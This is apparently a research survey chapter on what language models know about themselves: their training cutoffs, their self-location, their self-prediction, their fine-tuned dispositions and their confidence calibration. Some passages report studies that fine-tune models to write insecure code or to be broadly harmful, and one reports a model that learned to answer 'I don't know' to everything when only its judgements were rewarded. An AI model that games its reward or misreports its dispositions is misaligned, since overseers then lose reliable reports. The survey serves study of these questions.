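gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave September 2021 as its training cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that this reflects either very cautious post-training or poor self-assessment. But September 2021 was also the true cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model behind ChatGPT. The smaller gpt-oss-20b and the unrelated OpenChat 3.5 gave the same month, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave it as one of two answers. Most likely, these models all learned the date from text by or about ChatGPT.

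Gemma's answer is suspiciously exact. The 4B and 27B versions both gave the same day in November 2023, although the 4B version's knowledge fell off in January 2024 and the 27B version's in May. All four Llama models matched Meta's stated dates to the month, although their accuracy dropped months before those dates. This would be expected if the models were repeating a date from training or from the line in their prompt.

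Asking a model for a single cutoff date may be a mistake, because its knowledge of different sources can end at different times. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's knowledge of a particular source often ends well before the official cutoff, partly because recent snapshots of the web still contain many old pages. On the facts in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), which tests models for use in financial forecasting, Llama 3.3 70B fell to chance after mid-2021, about two years before its last drop on the news questions.

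Models taking the same benchmark also had to say whether they knew each fact. GPT-5 answered 76 per cent correctly but claimed to know only 38 per cent. When the experimenters told it to answer as of a past date, the share it claimed to know fell from 39 per cent to 1 per cent, but its accuracy barely changed.

### Knowing about model X and being model X

In 2022, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, distinguished between self-knowledge, introspection and self-location, which helps to sort these tests. He used "self-knowledge" more narrowly than researchers now do, to mean knowing relevant facts about the model with a certain name. Introspection meant knowing some of those facts directly, instead of inferring them from training data or observation. Self-location meant knowing that one is that model, so that one's beliefs about it guide one's actions.

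Suppose a model's training data includes an announcement that model X answers weather questions in German. When asked what language model X uses for these questions, the model correctly replies "German". But when a user asks it whether it will rain tomorrow, it answers in English, although it is model X. It can recite the fact but doesn't apply it to itself. *Taken out of context* (2023) illustrates this with a man who doesn't realise that he is Brad Pitt. If he reads that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine, he won't look for it.

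A model can have some of the three abilities without the others. Kokotajlo imagined a text predictor that knows everything published about itself, and can even foresee what researchers will find inside it, but never acts on that knowledge. He also imagined an assistant that readily applies what it learns about itself but can't report on its own processing.

Asking "who are you?" is a poor test of self-location, because a model could treat "I" and "model X" as interchangeable words without acting on the fact that it is model X. Kokotajlo proposed training on instructions for how several named models should continue certain prompts, without showing the prompts followed by those continuations. Researchers would then give the model a prompt and see whose instructions it followed. In a related 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, models passed a test after being fine-tuned on a description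 of it without examples. Facts in training text can therefore change how a model behaves as well as how it answers questions.

SAD has simpler items of this sort. One tells the reader to respond in German if it is an AI and in English if it isn't. A model that replies in German has acted on a fact about itself, but only that it is an AI, which is true of every model that takes the test. A model's mistakes about its own identity can also have practical effects. When users asked the early Spark for details of its programming interface, it sent them to an OpenAI page.

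### Tracing an answer to its source

A correct answer shows that a fact is in the model's weights or its context window and that the model can produce it when asked. Items like the German one show that the model can also act on the fact. Neither result shows where the fact came from. To find out, an experimenter has to change one possible source and see whether the answer changes.

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, studied how training affects a model's belief about the current year. They used OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public. Before post-training, the 1B version gave widely scattered years when asked in ten different ways. After the first stage of post-training, it always gave 2023, the most common year in that stage's data. They then repeated the training with every year in the data shifted by a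 fixed amount, and the answer shifted with it. When they moved the years forward by 200, the model answered 2223.

The system prompt could override this training. In 94.6 per cent of 351 trials, a version post-trained with a line stating the year gave the year stated in the system prompt.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also inferred the year from models' use of tense, without asking for it. They gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and found the first year for which "is" or "will" became more likely than "was". Across 13 models without post-training, that year fell within about ten months of the end of the training data on average, so the choice of tense was a fairly accurate indicator of the cutoff. Naming a year in the system prompt moved the switch in tense to that year in only 1.7 per cent of trials. When a prompt set the year to 1988, the model gave the year as 1988 but still preferred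 the past tense for years up to 2021.

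## Prediction and fine-tuning experiments: knowledge of dispositions

Developers have a record of a model's training cutoff, but not of dispositions such as how often it chooses a gamble over a sure thing or ends a number sequence with an even number. Some experimenters test what a model knows about its dispositions by asking it to predict what it would do in a hypothetical case and then presenting it with that case. Others first give the model a new disposition by *fine-tuning* it (training it further on a limited set of examples) and then ask it to describe how it behaves.

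### Models that predict their own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict small properties of answers they had not yet given. One prompt asked for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji". A model that would answer "Togo" should predict "o" as the second character of its response. Models also predicted whether a number they gave would be odd or even, and whether they would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The prediction and the answer came from separate conversations, and the models could not use chain of thought.

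At first, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of correct predictions about itself, taken from six datasets, and tested it on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

A model could improve this much just by learning patterns in the examples, so the experimenters also trained other models on the same records. After training on Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour, GPT-4o predicted it with 31.8 per cent accuracy, while Llama itself reached 48.5 per cent. In the reverse test, Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour with 36.6 per cent accuracy, against GPT-4o's own 49.4 per cent. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More data would probably not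 have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 showed little advantage, predicting its own behaviour only 0.8 percentage points more accurately than the other models did.

The self-trained models also predicted how often they would give each answer. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, it should predict "a" as the second character 70 per cent of the time. The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, so they gave no direct information about these frequencies. On a test with lists of animals, training Llama on its own behaviour still cut the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while training on another model's behaviour cut it only to 21.3.

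Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour to see whether its predictions would change too. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new training included no questions about the model's own behaviour, and it also changed the model's answers to prompts outside the training set. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent. The difference was large for questions about which ethical stance it would take (76.0 against 24.0 per cent) and small for the third character of its output (24.9 against 18.3). If the model had only been repeating facts it had learned about its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old answers more often.

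Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might compute "Fuji" in its earlier layers and extract the "u" in later ones. This would explain why the predictions changed along with the behaviour, since the simulation would run on the changed weights. It would also explain why, even after training, models could not beat the guessing baseline when predicting the length of their response, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. A single pass through a network's layers is enough to work out one word but not a whole story.

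The advantage also disappeared for a disposition that matters more to users. The 2024 version of *Looking Inward* describes training models to predict whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway their answers. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, well above the baseline of 50 per cent, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5 per cent accuracy. Llama's accuracy therefore did not require any access to itself that GPT-4o lacked.

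### Similar models as the outsiders

GPT-4o and Llama learned from different data, so each may be bad at predicting the other for reasons unrelated to introspection. A stricter comparison would use predictions from a model almost identical to the target. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) made this comparison without fine-tuning any models for the task. It tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

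The experiment used pairs of sentences, S₁ and S₂, of which only one is grammatical. A model's direct preference is the difference between the log probabilities it gives the two sentences as text:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The experimenters also asked the model about the sentences, for example which one was better English, and had it answer "1" or "2". The difference between the log probabilities of the two answers is a second measure, ΔMeta. If a model uses its own probabilities when it judges a sentence, its ΔMeta should correlate more strongly with its own ΔDirect than with the ΔDirect of a nearly identical model.

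For the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, Song and colleagues found that no model's judgements correlated with its own probabilities above 0.25. The judgements correlated about as well with the probabilities of a nearly identical model. After controlling for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's judgements matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected. Yet the models judged grammar accurately. Those with at least 70 billion parameters did better when asked about the sentences than when scored on their probabilities, so their judgements must draw partly on other knowledge.

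This result may not show a failure of self-knowledge, because "Which sentence is better English?" is a question about English, and a model trained on grammar books can answer it without using its own probabilities. This concern applies less to the experiment's other test, in which models chose the better next word in several kinds of text, including grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. Nonsense has no correct continuation, so a model has little basis for choosing except its own probabilities. The models' choices still showed no special relation to their own probabilities.

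Song and colleagues' results conflict less with Binder and colleagues' than they might seem to, because Binder's models also predicted their own behavior poorly before they were trained to do so, and Song's models had no such training. But Binder and colleagues never compared a model with a very similar one, so nobody knows how much of the advantage they measured would remain if they had.

Later experiments give conflicting results on whether the self-prediction advantage exists even over a different model. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to judge claims about how they would behave if a prompt were different. Training helped, but each model, when trained on the other's behaviour, predicted it as well as the other did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage, and a model's general capability mattered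 at least as much as whether it was explaining itself. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped a separate predictor more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. But the competing explanations came from different model families, so the result doesn't answer the objection about similarity.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the type of behaviour tested. Blandfort and Pawar tested tendencies such as caving to pushback and found that models' predictions about themselves matched other models' behaviour almost as well as their own. When a model saw only a description of the situation, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.04. Showing the model its own record on other cases raised the correlation to 0.19, but a separate model that saw the same record reached 0.28. For behaviours that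 are harmful at high rates, models also estimated rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Fine-tuning a model on its own record improved narrow predictions but also changed its behaviour, so the model was partly describing its behaviour before the training.

### Dispositions added by fine-tuning

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, avoided part of this problem by creating the disposition themselves. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles. The models could then say that they were risk-seeking, with no examples of their choices in the context window. They could not have copied this description from the fine-tuning data, which contained no descriptions of the behaviour.

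Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these tests on open models to find out how small a change would produce the effect. The models learned to make risky choices in the first test, to write code with security flaws in the second, and to play Make Me Say in the third, a game in which the model tries to get its partner to say a target word without saying it first. The researchers fine-tuned the models with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen network, and restricted it to about the simplest possible change in one layer. They then replaced the adapter with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations regardless of the text.

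| Trained behaviour | Example question | Accurate self-descriptions with the small adapter | With an optimised steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | "Do you write secure or insecure code?" | 85% | 87% |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | "What word do you want the user to say?" | 66% | 66% |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | Same question | 56% | 61% |

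A single vector was therefore enough to produce these self-descriptions, but only for the behaviour in its own experiment. Vectors from the risk experiment produced the insecure-code description in about 20 per cent of answers, and vectors from the code experiment produced the risk description in about 10 per cent. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that the activations have no general "self-awareness" direction.

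A vector that pushes a model towards risk might make it choose the gamble and also make it answer "risk" when offered the words "risk" and "safety". The model would then describe itself correctly without examining anything, much as in Lindsey's thought experiment about the word "love". This explanation accounts less well for the Make Me Say results, because a successful player must avoid the target word. The reports were also less reliable in that experiment. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* interprets a similar result by Wang and colleagues more favourably, suggesting that this kind of self-knowledge may share mechanisms with the detection of injected concepts.

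Song and colleagues offer a related explanation for the insecure-code result. The original training text may already connect unsafe code with people saying that they produce dangerous code, so fine-tuning a model on unsafe code makes it more likely to say this about itself. The same concern could apply to *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026), which fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to make models broadly harmful, and then on data that reverses this. The harmful versions rated themselves as more harmful than the original model and the realigned versions did. The ratings followed the behaviour, so they are useful as a warning sign. But a model that has learned to produce harmful text in general may also describe itself as harmful as part of that pattern, in which case its rating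 would not be a report on its other behaviour.

A model can also have a strong disposition that it is unable to describe. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without five banned ingredients. Compliance rose from 4 to about 90 per cent, but the average number of banned ingredients the model could name fell from 0.48 to 0.16 with ordinary fine-tuning, and to 0.07 with training by reward. The test is hard because the model has to report the constraint using the words it has learned to avoid. The reward penalised those words in any context, and Agarwal found that the model also lost much of its ability to answer third-person questions about the constraint. Adding explicit self-descriptions to the training did not restore the reports.

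### Hidden preference weights

A single word can correctly describe something as broad as a tendency towards risk, so a model might report it correctly by association. To make this unlikely, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini precise numerical preferences. They invented 100 shoppers, each with one kind of purchase to make, such as a condo for Macbeth. Each shopper had random weights between −100 and +100 for five attributes of the purchase, such as ceiling height.

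Suppose a shopper for washing machines has a weight of −100 for noise and −40 for price. Machine A is quieter than the otherwise equal machine B by 0.3 of the possible range, but more expensive by 0.5 of the range. A gains 30 points for noise and loses 20 for price, so the shopper buys A. The models saw 50 such choices per shopper but never the weights. They could not guess the weights from common sense, because someone choosing a home, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

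To find out which weights the models had learned, the experimenters had them make new choices and fitted a statistical model to those choices. The learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the experimenters asked the models to imagine making a choice and state only how heavily they weighted each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 and 0.50. Without the fine-tuning, the same models' statements correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

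Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the shoppers and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved reports for 100 new shoppers whose preferences the models had to make up for themselves. For GPT-4o, that correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. This improvement is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense about what people want in a cereal could guide both the choices and the reports. The experiment did not test whether an outside model could guess these preferences.

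In October 2026, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau extended the design to open models in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, which let them examine the networks as well as the answers. They trained Qwen3 models only on choices, not on reports, and measured two correlations. *Decision performance* compares the weights behind the model's choices with the intended weights. *Faithfulness* compares the weights behind its choices with the weights it reports.

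The 32B model learned to make good choices long before it could report on them accurately. Between 1,000 and 3,000 training steps, its decision performance rose from 0.82 to 0.92, while its faithfulness rose from 0.25 to 0.83. Smaller models reached about 0.9 on decision performance but never learned to report accurately, and the 4B and 8B models' reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices. The delay may be particular to Qwen3. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, either the two scores rose together or faithfulness stayed low.

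The improvement seems to come partly from where the network stores the preferences. Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained adapter layer by layer and found that the faithful version depended on layers five or six positions earlier than the unfaithful one. They suspect that the part of the network that puts preferences into words can use them only if they are available early enough. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14B model whose reports had been poor, and its reports became markedly more faithful. Training only the late layers did not have this effect, so training fewer weights can't explain the improvement.

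The similarity scores for choosing and reporting, 0.34 in faithful models and 0.08 in unfaithful ones, come from small new adapters that the experimenters added to the 1,000-step and 3,000-step versions. They trained each adapter on a single new shopper and kept 32 pairs in which both adapters scored at least 0.9 on decisions, but the 1,000-step version scored below 0.3 on faithfulness and the 3,000-step version above 0.9. They then gradually increased each adapter's strength from zero to full and estimated how much each part of it contributed to the model's choices and reports. The contribution to reports peaked at layer 38 in both groups. The contribution to choices also peaked there in the faithful models, but peaked at layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

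These contributions are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues also ran an intervention. They ranked an adapter's parts by importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that choices and reports share a mechanism in the faithful models.

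It is less clear whether the similarity score alone could identify a faithful model. The two groups' scores overlap, and the groups also differ in training time. A supplementary test avoided that difference by comparing 100 shoppers within the 1,000-step version, and found a correlation of only 0.20 between similarity and faithfulness, with a 95 per cent interval from just above zero to 0.38.

### Stored descriptions, simulation and readout

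Self-simulation can explain how a model predicts the second letter of "Togo", but it doesn't easily explain reports of preference weights. Simulating one purchase yields one choice, which is far too little information to recover five weights. A model could get more information by simulating several purchases in a chain of thought. This may be why reports stayed fairly faithful throughout training when Atkinson and colleagues let the model reason first, although they tested this in only one training run. Without written reasoning, the model must have some other source for the weights it reports.

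Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate reports could come from a stored self-description. Training a model to choose in a certain way might also teach it to describe itself accurately, without any inspection when it answers. Singh and colleagues cite this possibility as a reason not to treat the reports as monitoring. The Qwen3 results count against the simplest version of the idea, since the model chose well for a long time while describing its choices badly. The shared parts also suggest that accurate reports draw on the preferences that drive the choices rather than on a separate description.

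Even so, a model can report a stored preference without monitoring any decision. It could use "this shopper dislikes noise" both to make a choice and to report the preference, just as it can use the fact that Paris is the capital of France both to plan a trip and to answer a quiz question. That would be self-modelling in Lindsey's sense, not introspection.

An experimenter could try to separate these possibilities by changing a preference only where the model computes its choice and checking whether the report changes too. None of the experiments above quite does this. Binder et al. and Vaugrante et al. changed behaviour by fine-tuning, which can also change the self-description directly. The steering vectors act while the model runs, but a single vector can affect the choice and the description independently. Atkinson's intervention comes closest, though it switches learned preferences on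 and off instead of giving them new values.

All the preferences in the last two studies also belong to fictitious characters. The prompt tells the model to imagine that it is Prometheus choosing a hotel and then asks how heavily "you" weighted the room size. The same model holds 100 sets of preferences, many of which would conflict if they were its own. The match between choices and reports is therefore a more direct test of grounding than of self-knowledge, because accurate reports about a character's preferences reveal little about the model's own.

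## Confidence compared with accuracy: knowledge of capabilities and limits

Experimenters need an answer key to test what a model knows about its capabilities, but not to test what it knows about its dispositions. They record whether the model answers each question correctly and how confident it is, then compare the two over hundreds or thousands of questions.

### How and when experimenters measure confidence

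The simplest method is to ask the model for a number, such as its percentage chance of being right. This works with any chatbot, but models use the scale badly. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) cites work by Dai in which more than 78 per cent of responses on a 0 to 100 scale fell on three round numbers. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), small models gave the highest possible confidence about 92 per cent of the time on average.

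Asking models about "confidence" may be part of the problem. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 38 tasks and then rate their confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities from 1 to 10. Effort or ability ratings usually predicted failure better than confidence ratings did. Using each model's most predictive rating instead of its confidence rating improved prediction by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, though picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates the gain.

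Another method uses the probabilities that the model computes for each *token*, the word or piece of a word that it writes next. For an answer of L tokens, the average log probability is

(1/L) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

and a higher value means more confidence. Experimenters can also ask a yes-no question, such as whether the model knows the answer, and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Some companies don't reveal these probabilities for their models.

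The third method is to ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the sampling, and count how often the answers agree. A model that answers 4042 in eight samples out of ten gets a confidence of 0.8 in that answer.

Only the first method and the yes-no question ask the model about itself. In the others, the experimenter infers confidence from the model's ordinary answers. The probability of an answer belongs to the first-order process, and it can be low just because the answer can be phrased in several good ways. Cacioli calls this probability a measure of fluency. If it separates right answers from wrong ones, the network's output contains information about reliability, but the model may be unable to report that information.

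The timing of the confidence question also matters. Before attempting a problem, a model has only the problem to go on. Afterwards it can reread its answer, but this doesn't always help. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) cites two studies in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before. On long tasks, experimenters can also ask at every step. Predictions need care when models reason in a hidden chain of thought, because a model may already have solved a short problem there before predicting whether it can.

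### Calibration and sensitivity

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. One says it is 70 per cent confident every time. Its confidence matches its overall accuracy, so it is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 30 wrong answers. The other model uses two levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
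| 95% | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| 40% | 10 | 20 | 33% |

This model is overconfident at both levels. A common measure of calibration, the *expected calibration error* (ECE), is found by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. The gaps are about 9 and 7 percentage points, so the ECE is about 0.085. The model whose confidence is always 70 per cent has an ECE of zero.

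Yet the overconfident model is more useful because it has better metacognitive sensitivity. A user could accept the answers it gives with 95 per cent confidence, of which 86 per cent are right, and check the rest. The usual measure of metacognitive sensitivity is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve shows what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong answers have confidence above each possible threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half.

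With 70 right and 30 wrong answers, there are 2,100 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 60 × 20 = 1,200 of them, and the two are tied in another 60 × 10 + 10 × 20 = 800. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,200 + 400) / 2,100, or 0.76. For the model that always gives 70 per cent as its confidence, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

Anyone who has the overconfident model's record can correct its calibration by reading "95" as 86 and "40" as 33. The model itself doesn't change, and its AUROC stays at 0.76. Relabelling can't separate the other model's right answers from its wrong ones, because it gives both the same number.

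Real models also differ in this way. *System Switch* (2026) compared five models that each answered between 54 and 60 per cent of the same 600 questions correctly. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.89, and the two most accurate models had the least informative confidence. The two best-calibrated models ranked in the middle on AUROC.

Sensitivity determines how much accuracy a user gains by keeping only the answers in which a model is most confident. Cacioli measured this gain on trivia questions for four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the average log probability of each answer as the measure of confidence. Keeping the more confident half of the answers raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Base by 26 points, from 48 to 74 per cent. Gemma-2, the most accurate of the four but the least sensitive, gained 17 points. A user can benefit from selecting answers this way whatever process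 produces the confidence.

### Correcting for performance on the task

A high AUROC doesn't necessarily mean that a model is good at monitoring itself. Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and is more confident when the evidence in a review is stronger. If most reviews are clear, it makes mistakes mainly on the few borderline ones, where its confidence is low. If most are borderline, its right and wrong answers rest on similarly weak evidence and get similar confidence. The model therefore has a higher AUROC on the clearer set, even though it uses evidence in the same way with both sets.

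Psychologists correct for this with signal detection theory, which measures how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart. For the reviews, the hit rate is the share of positive reviews that the model calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews that it calls positive. Performance on the task is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A model with a hit rate of 84 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent has z values of about 1 and −1, so its d′ is about 2.

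*Meta-d′* is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. It has the same units as d′, so experimenters can divide it by d′ to get the *M-ratio*, which is 1 if the confidence ratings reflect all the information behind the answers. If the film-review model had a meta-d′ of 1.5, its M-ratio would be 0.75, meaning that its ratings reflected only some of this information. The ratio can exceed 1 if the model gets more information between answering and rating.

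Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, whether sentences came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from a sentence. Each task had at least 10,000 trials, and the models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Their M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so their ratings reflected much but not all of the available information.

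The correction changed some of the conclusions. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's AUROCs each differed between tasks, but neither model's M-ratio differed significantly between tasks. Mistral had a lower AUROC on speech and writing than DeepSeek had on film reviews, but a higher M-ratio. Servajean and Servajean caution that the M-ratio may also depend partly on task performance.

It is also hard to apply to open-ended questions. "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" doesn't offer two alternatives, so there is no d′ to use as the denominator. An earlier version of Cacioli's paper treated "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives. But d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of correctness and confidence, which forces their ratio close to 1. The current version uses a measure from information theory instead:

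I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

This measures what share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right goes away once the model's confidence is known. It is 0 for one model in the worked case and about 0.22 for the other. Cacioli's four models scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on trivia, and the measure ranked them in the same order as AUROC did. It adjusts for how often a model is right but doesn't compare the model's confidence with an ideal observer's.

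Open-ended answers are also harder to mark. Cacioli originally reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was. But the automatic marker often rejected right answers inside longer sentences, missing 53 per cent of one model's right answers and 26 per cent of another's. Correcting the marking weakened this relationship on one set of questions and eliminated it on the other. Such errors can also make a model look overconfident, because some right answers it was confident in are marked wrong.

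### Predicting success before and during a task

The best-known early work on this topic is by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022. They introduced P(IK), the "probability that I know", which a model gives before answering. According to *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. The models they tested are several generations old. Their questions were also mostly about knowledge, whereas people increasingly give models long tasks that involve software tools.

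Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems. The models attempted the problems separately, with hidden reasoning turned off. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve (AUROC above 0.5). More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to have higher AUROCs, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

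In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered the models nine jobs in a row, each paying $1 for a success and costing $1 for a failure. They chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them. Even with their earlier failures in the context window, all the models predicted that they would succeed more than half the time. Some, such as Claude Sonnet 3.5, earned more as they went on, but mainly because they accepted fewer jobs, not because they got better at telling which ones they could do.

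The third experiment used 499 multi-step software repairs. After every step, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task, but only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC at the end than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models quickly became confident on tasks they would complete, which at first raised their AUROC. Their confidence then gradually rose on tasks they would fail, and the AUROC fell below its starting value.

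In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, by contrast, the agents became less confident as they worked, but by similar amounts whether they succeeded or failed. In both studies, a model's confidence could change a good deal during a task without becoming a better guide to the outcome.

Some newer models are still overconfident before they attempt a task. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder one, all the models lowered their predictions, but their success rates fell further, so the gaps grew by two or three points.

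### The effect of reasoning

On the software repairs, Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models were no better than the others in overconfidence or AUROC, and some were worse. They had expected models that reason at length to notice more of their own mistakes. Liu and colleagues describe work by Sha and colleagues in which long reasoning improved models' answers but reduced their metacognitive sensitivity. Training small models on the written reasoning of large ones also reduced this sensitivity.

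The effect seems to depend on the task. On short factual questions, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between reasoning models and ordinary assistants in both ECE and AUROC. The paper suggests that these questions require too little reasoning for it to matter. Studies also disagree about the general direction of the effect. For example, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a paper by Yoon and colleagues titled *Reasoning models better express their confidence*.

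Some of the disagreement may come from how experimenters measure confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Reasoning usually worsened the calibration of the answer's probability, but it improved the calibration of agreement among samples in all 16 comparisons. A likely explanation is that once a model has written an argument for an answer, it gives that answer a high probability whether or not the argument is sound. Separate samples can contain different arguments, so disagreement among them still indicates uncertainty. These results measure calibration, so they don't show whether reasoning improves sensitivity.

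Stated confidence may have the same weakness as the probability of the answer. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) used prompts to vary how much models reasoned, and reports that reasoning inflates their stated confidence. The paper notes that this confidence may reflect how fluent the preceding reasoning was. If so, the model would be judging its own text much as another reader would.

### Training models to judge what they know

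In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) tried to improve sensitivity directly. They asked the model each trivia question in one conversation and asked whether it knew the answer in another. Their main measure, d′type2, uses the same formula as d′, but a "yes" counts as a hit if the model answers the question correctly and as a false alarm if it gets the question wrong. If "95%" counts as "yes" and "40%" as "no", the overconfident model in the worked case has a d′type2 of about 1.5.

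| Model | Accuracy | Says it knows | d′type2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 93% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 82% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 18% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B after training | 51% | 51% | 1.02 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Gemma 3 4B after training | 56% | 53% | 0.92 |

Gemini's yes-no judgements of whether it knew the answer matched its results on 91 per cent of questions. Answering "yes" every time would have matched on 93 per cent, because Gemini got that share of the questions right. The figures imply that Gemini answered "yes" for about 88 per cent of the questions it got wrong, while Claude did so for about 53 per cent of the questions that it got wrong.

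The training method, ESMA, is a form of artificial evolution. It makes many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, tests each copy on both kinds of question, and moves the model's weights towards those of the best-scoring copies. A copy gets one point for a right answer and one for correctly judging whether it knows the answer. The point for right answers is necessary because, when the experimenters rewarded only correct judgements, the model learned to reply "I don't know" to everything.

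Besides evolution, reinforcement learning can also improve sensitivity. GRPO, a common form of it, raised the d′type2 of Qwen2.5 3B to 0.87. Training for calibration improved sensitivity much less. It cut the same model's ECE from 0.73 to 0.02 but raised its AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.64, while ESMA raised AUROC to 0.75.

Because d′type2 doesn't correct for task performance, the table is unreliable evidence that a small trained model knows its limits better than GPT 5.2 does. GPT 5.2 makes few mistakes, and those may be on questions where mistakes are unusually hard to notice. Comparing each small model before and after training gives better evidence, though some of the models also became more accurate.

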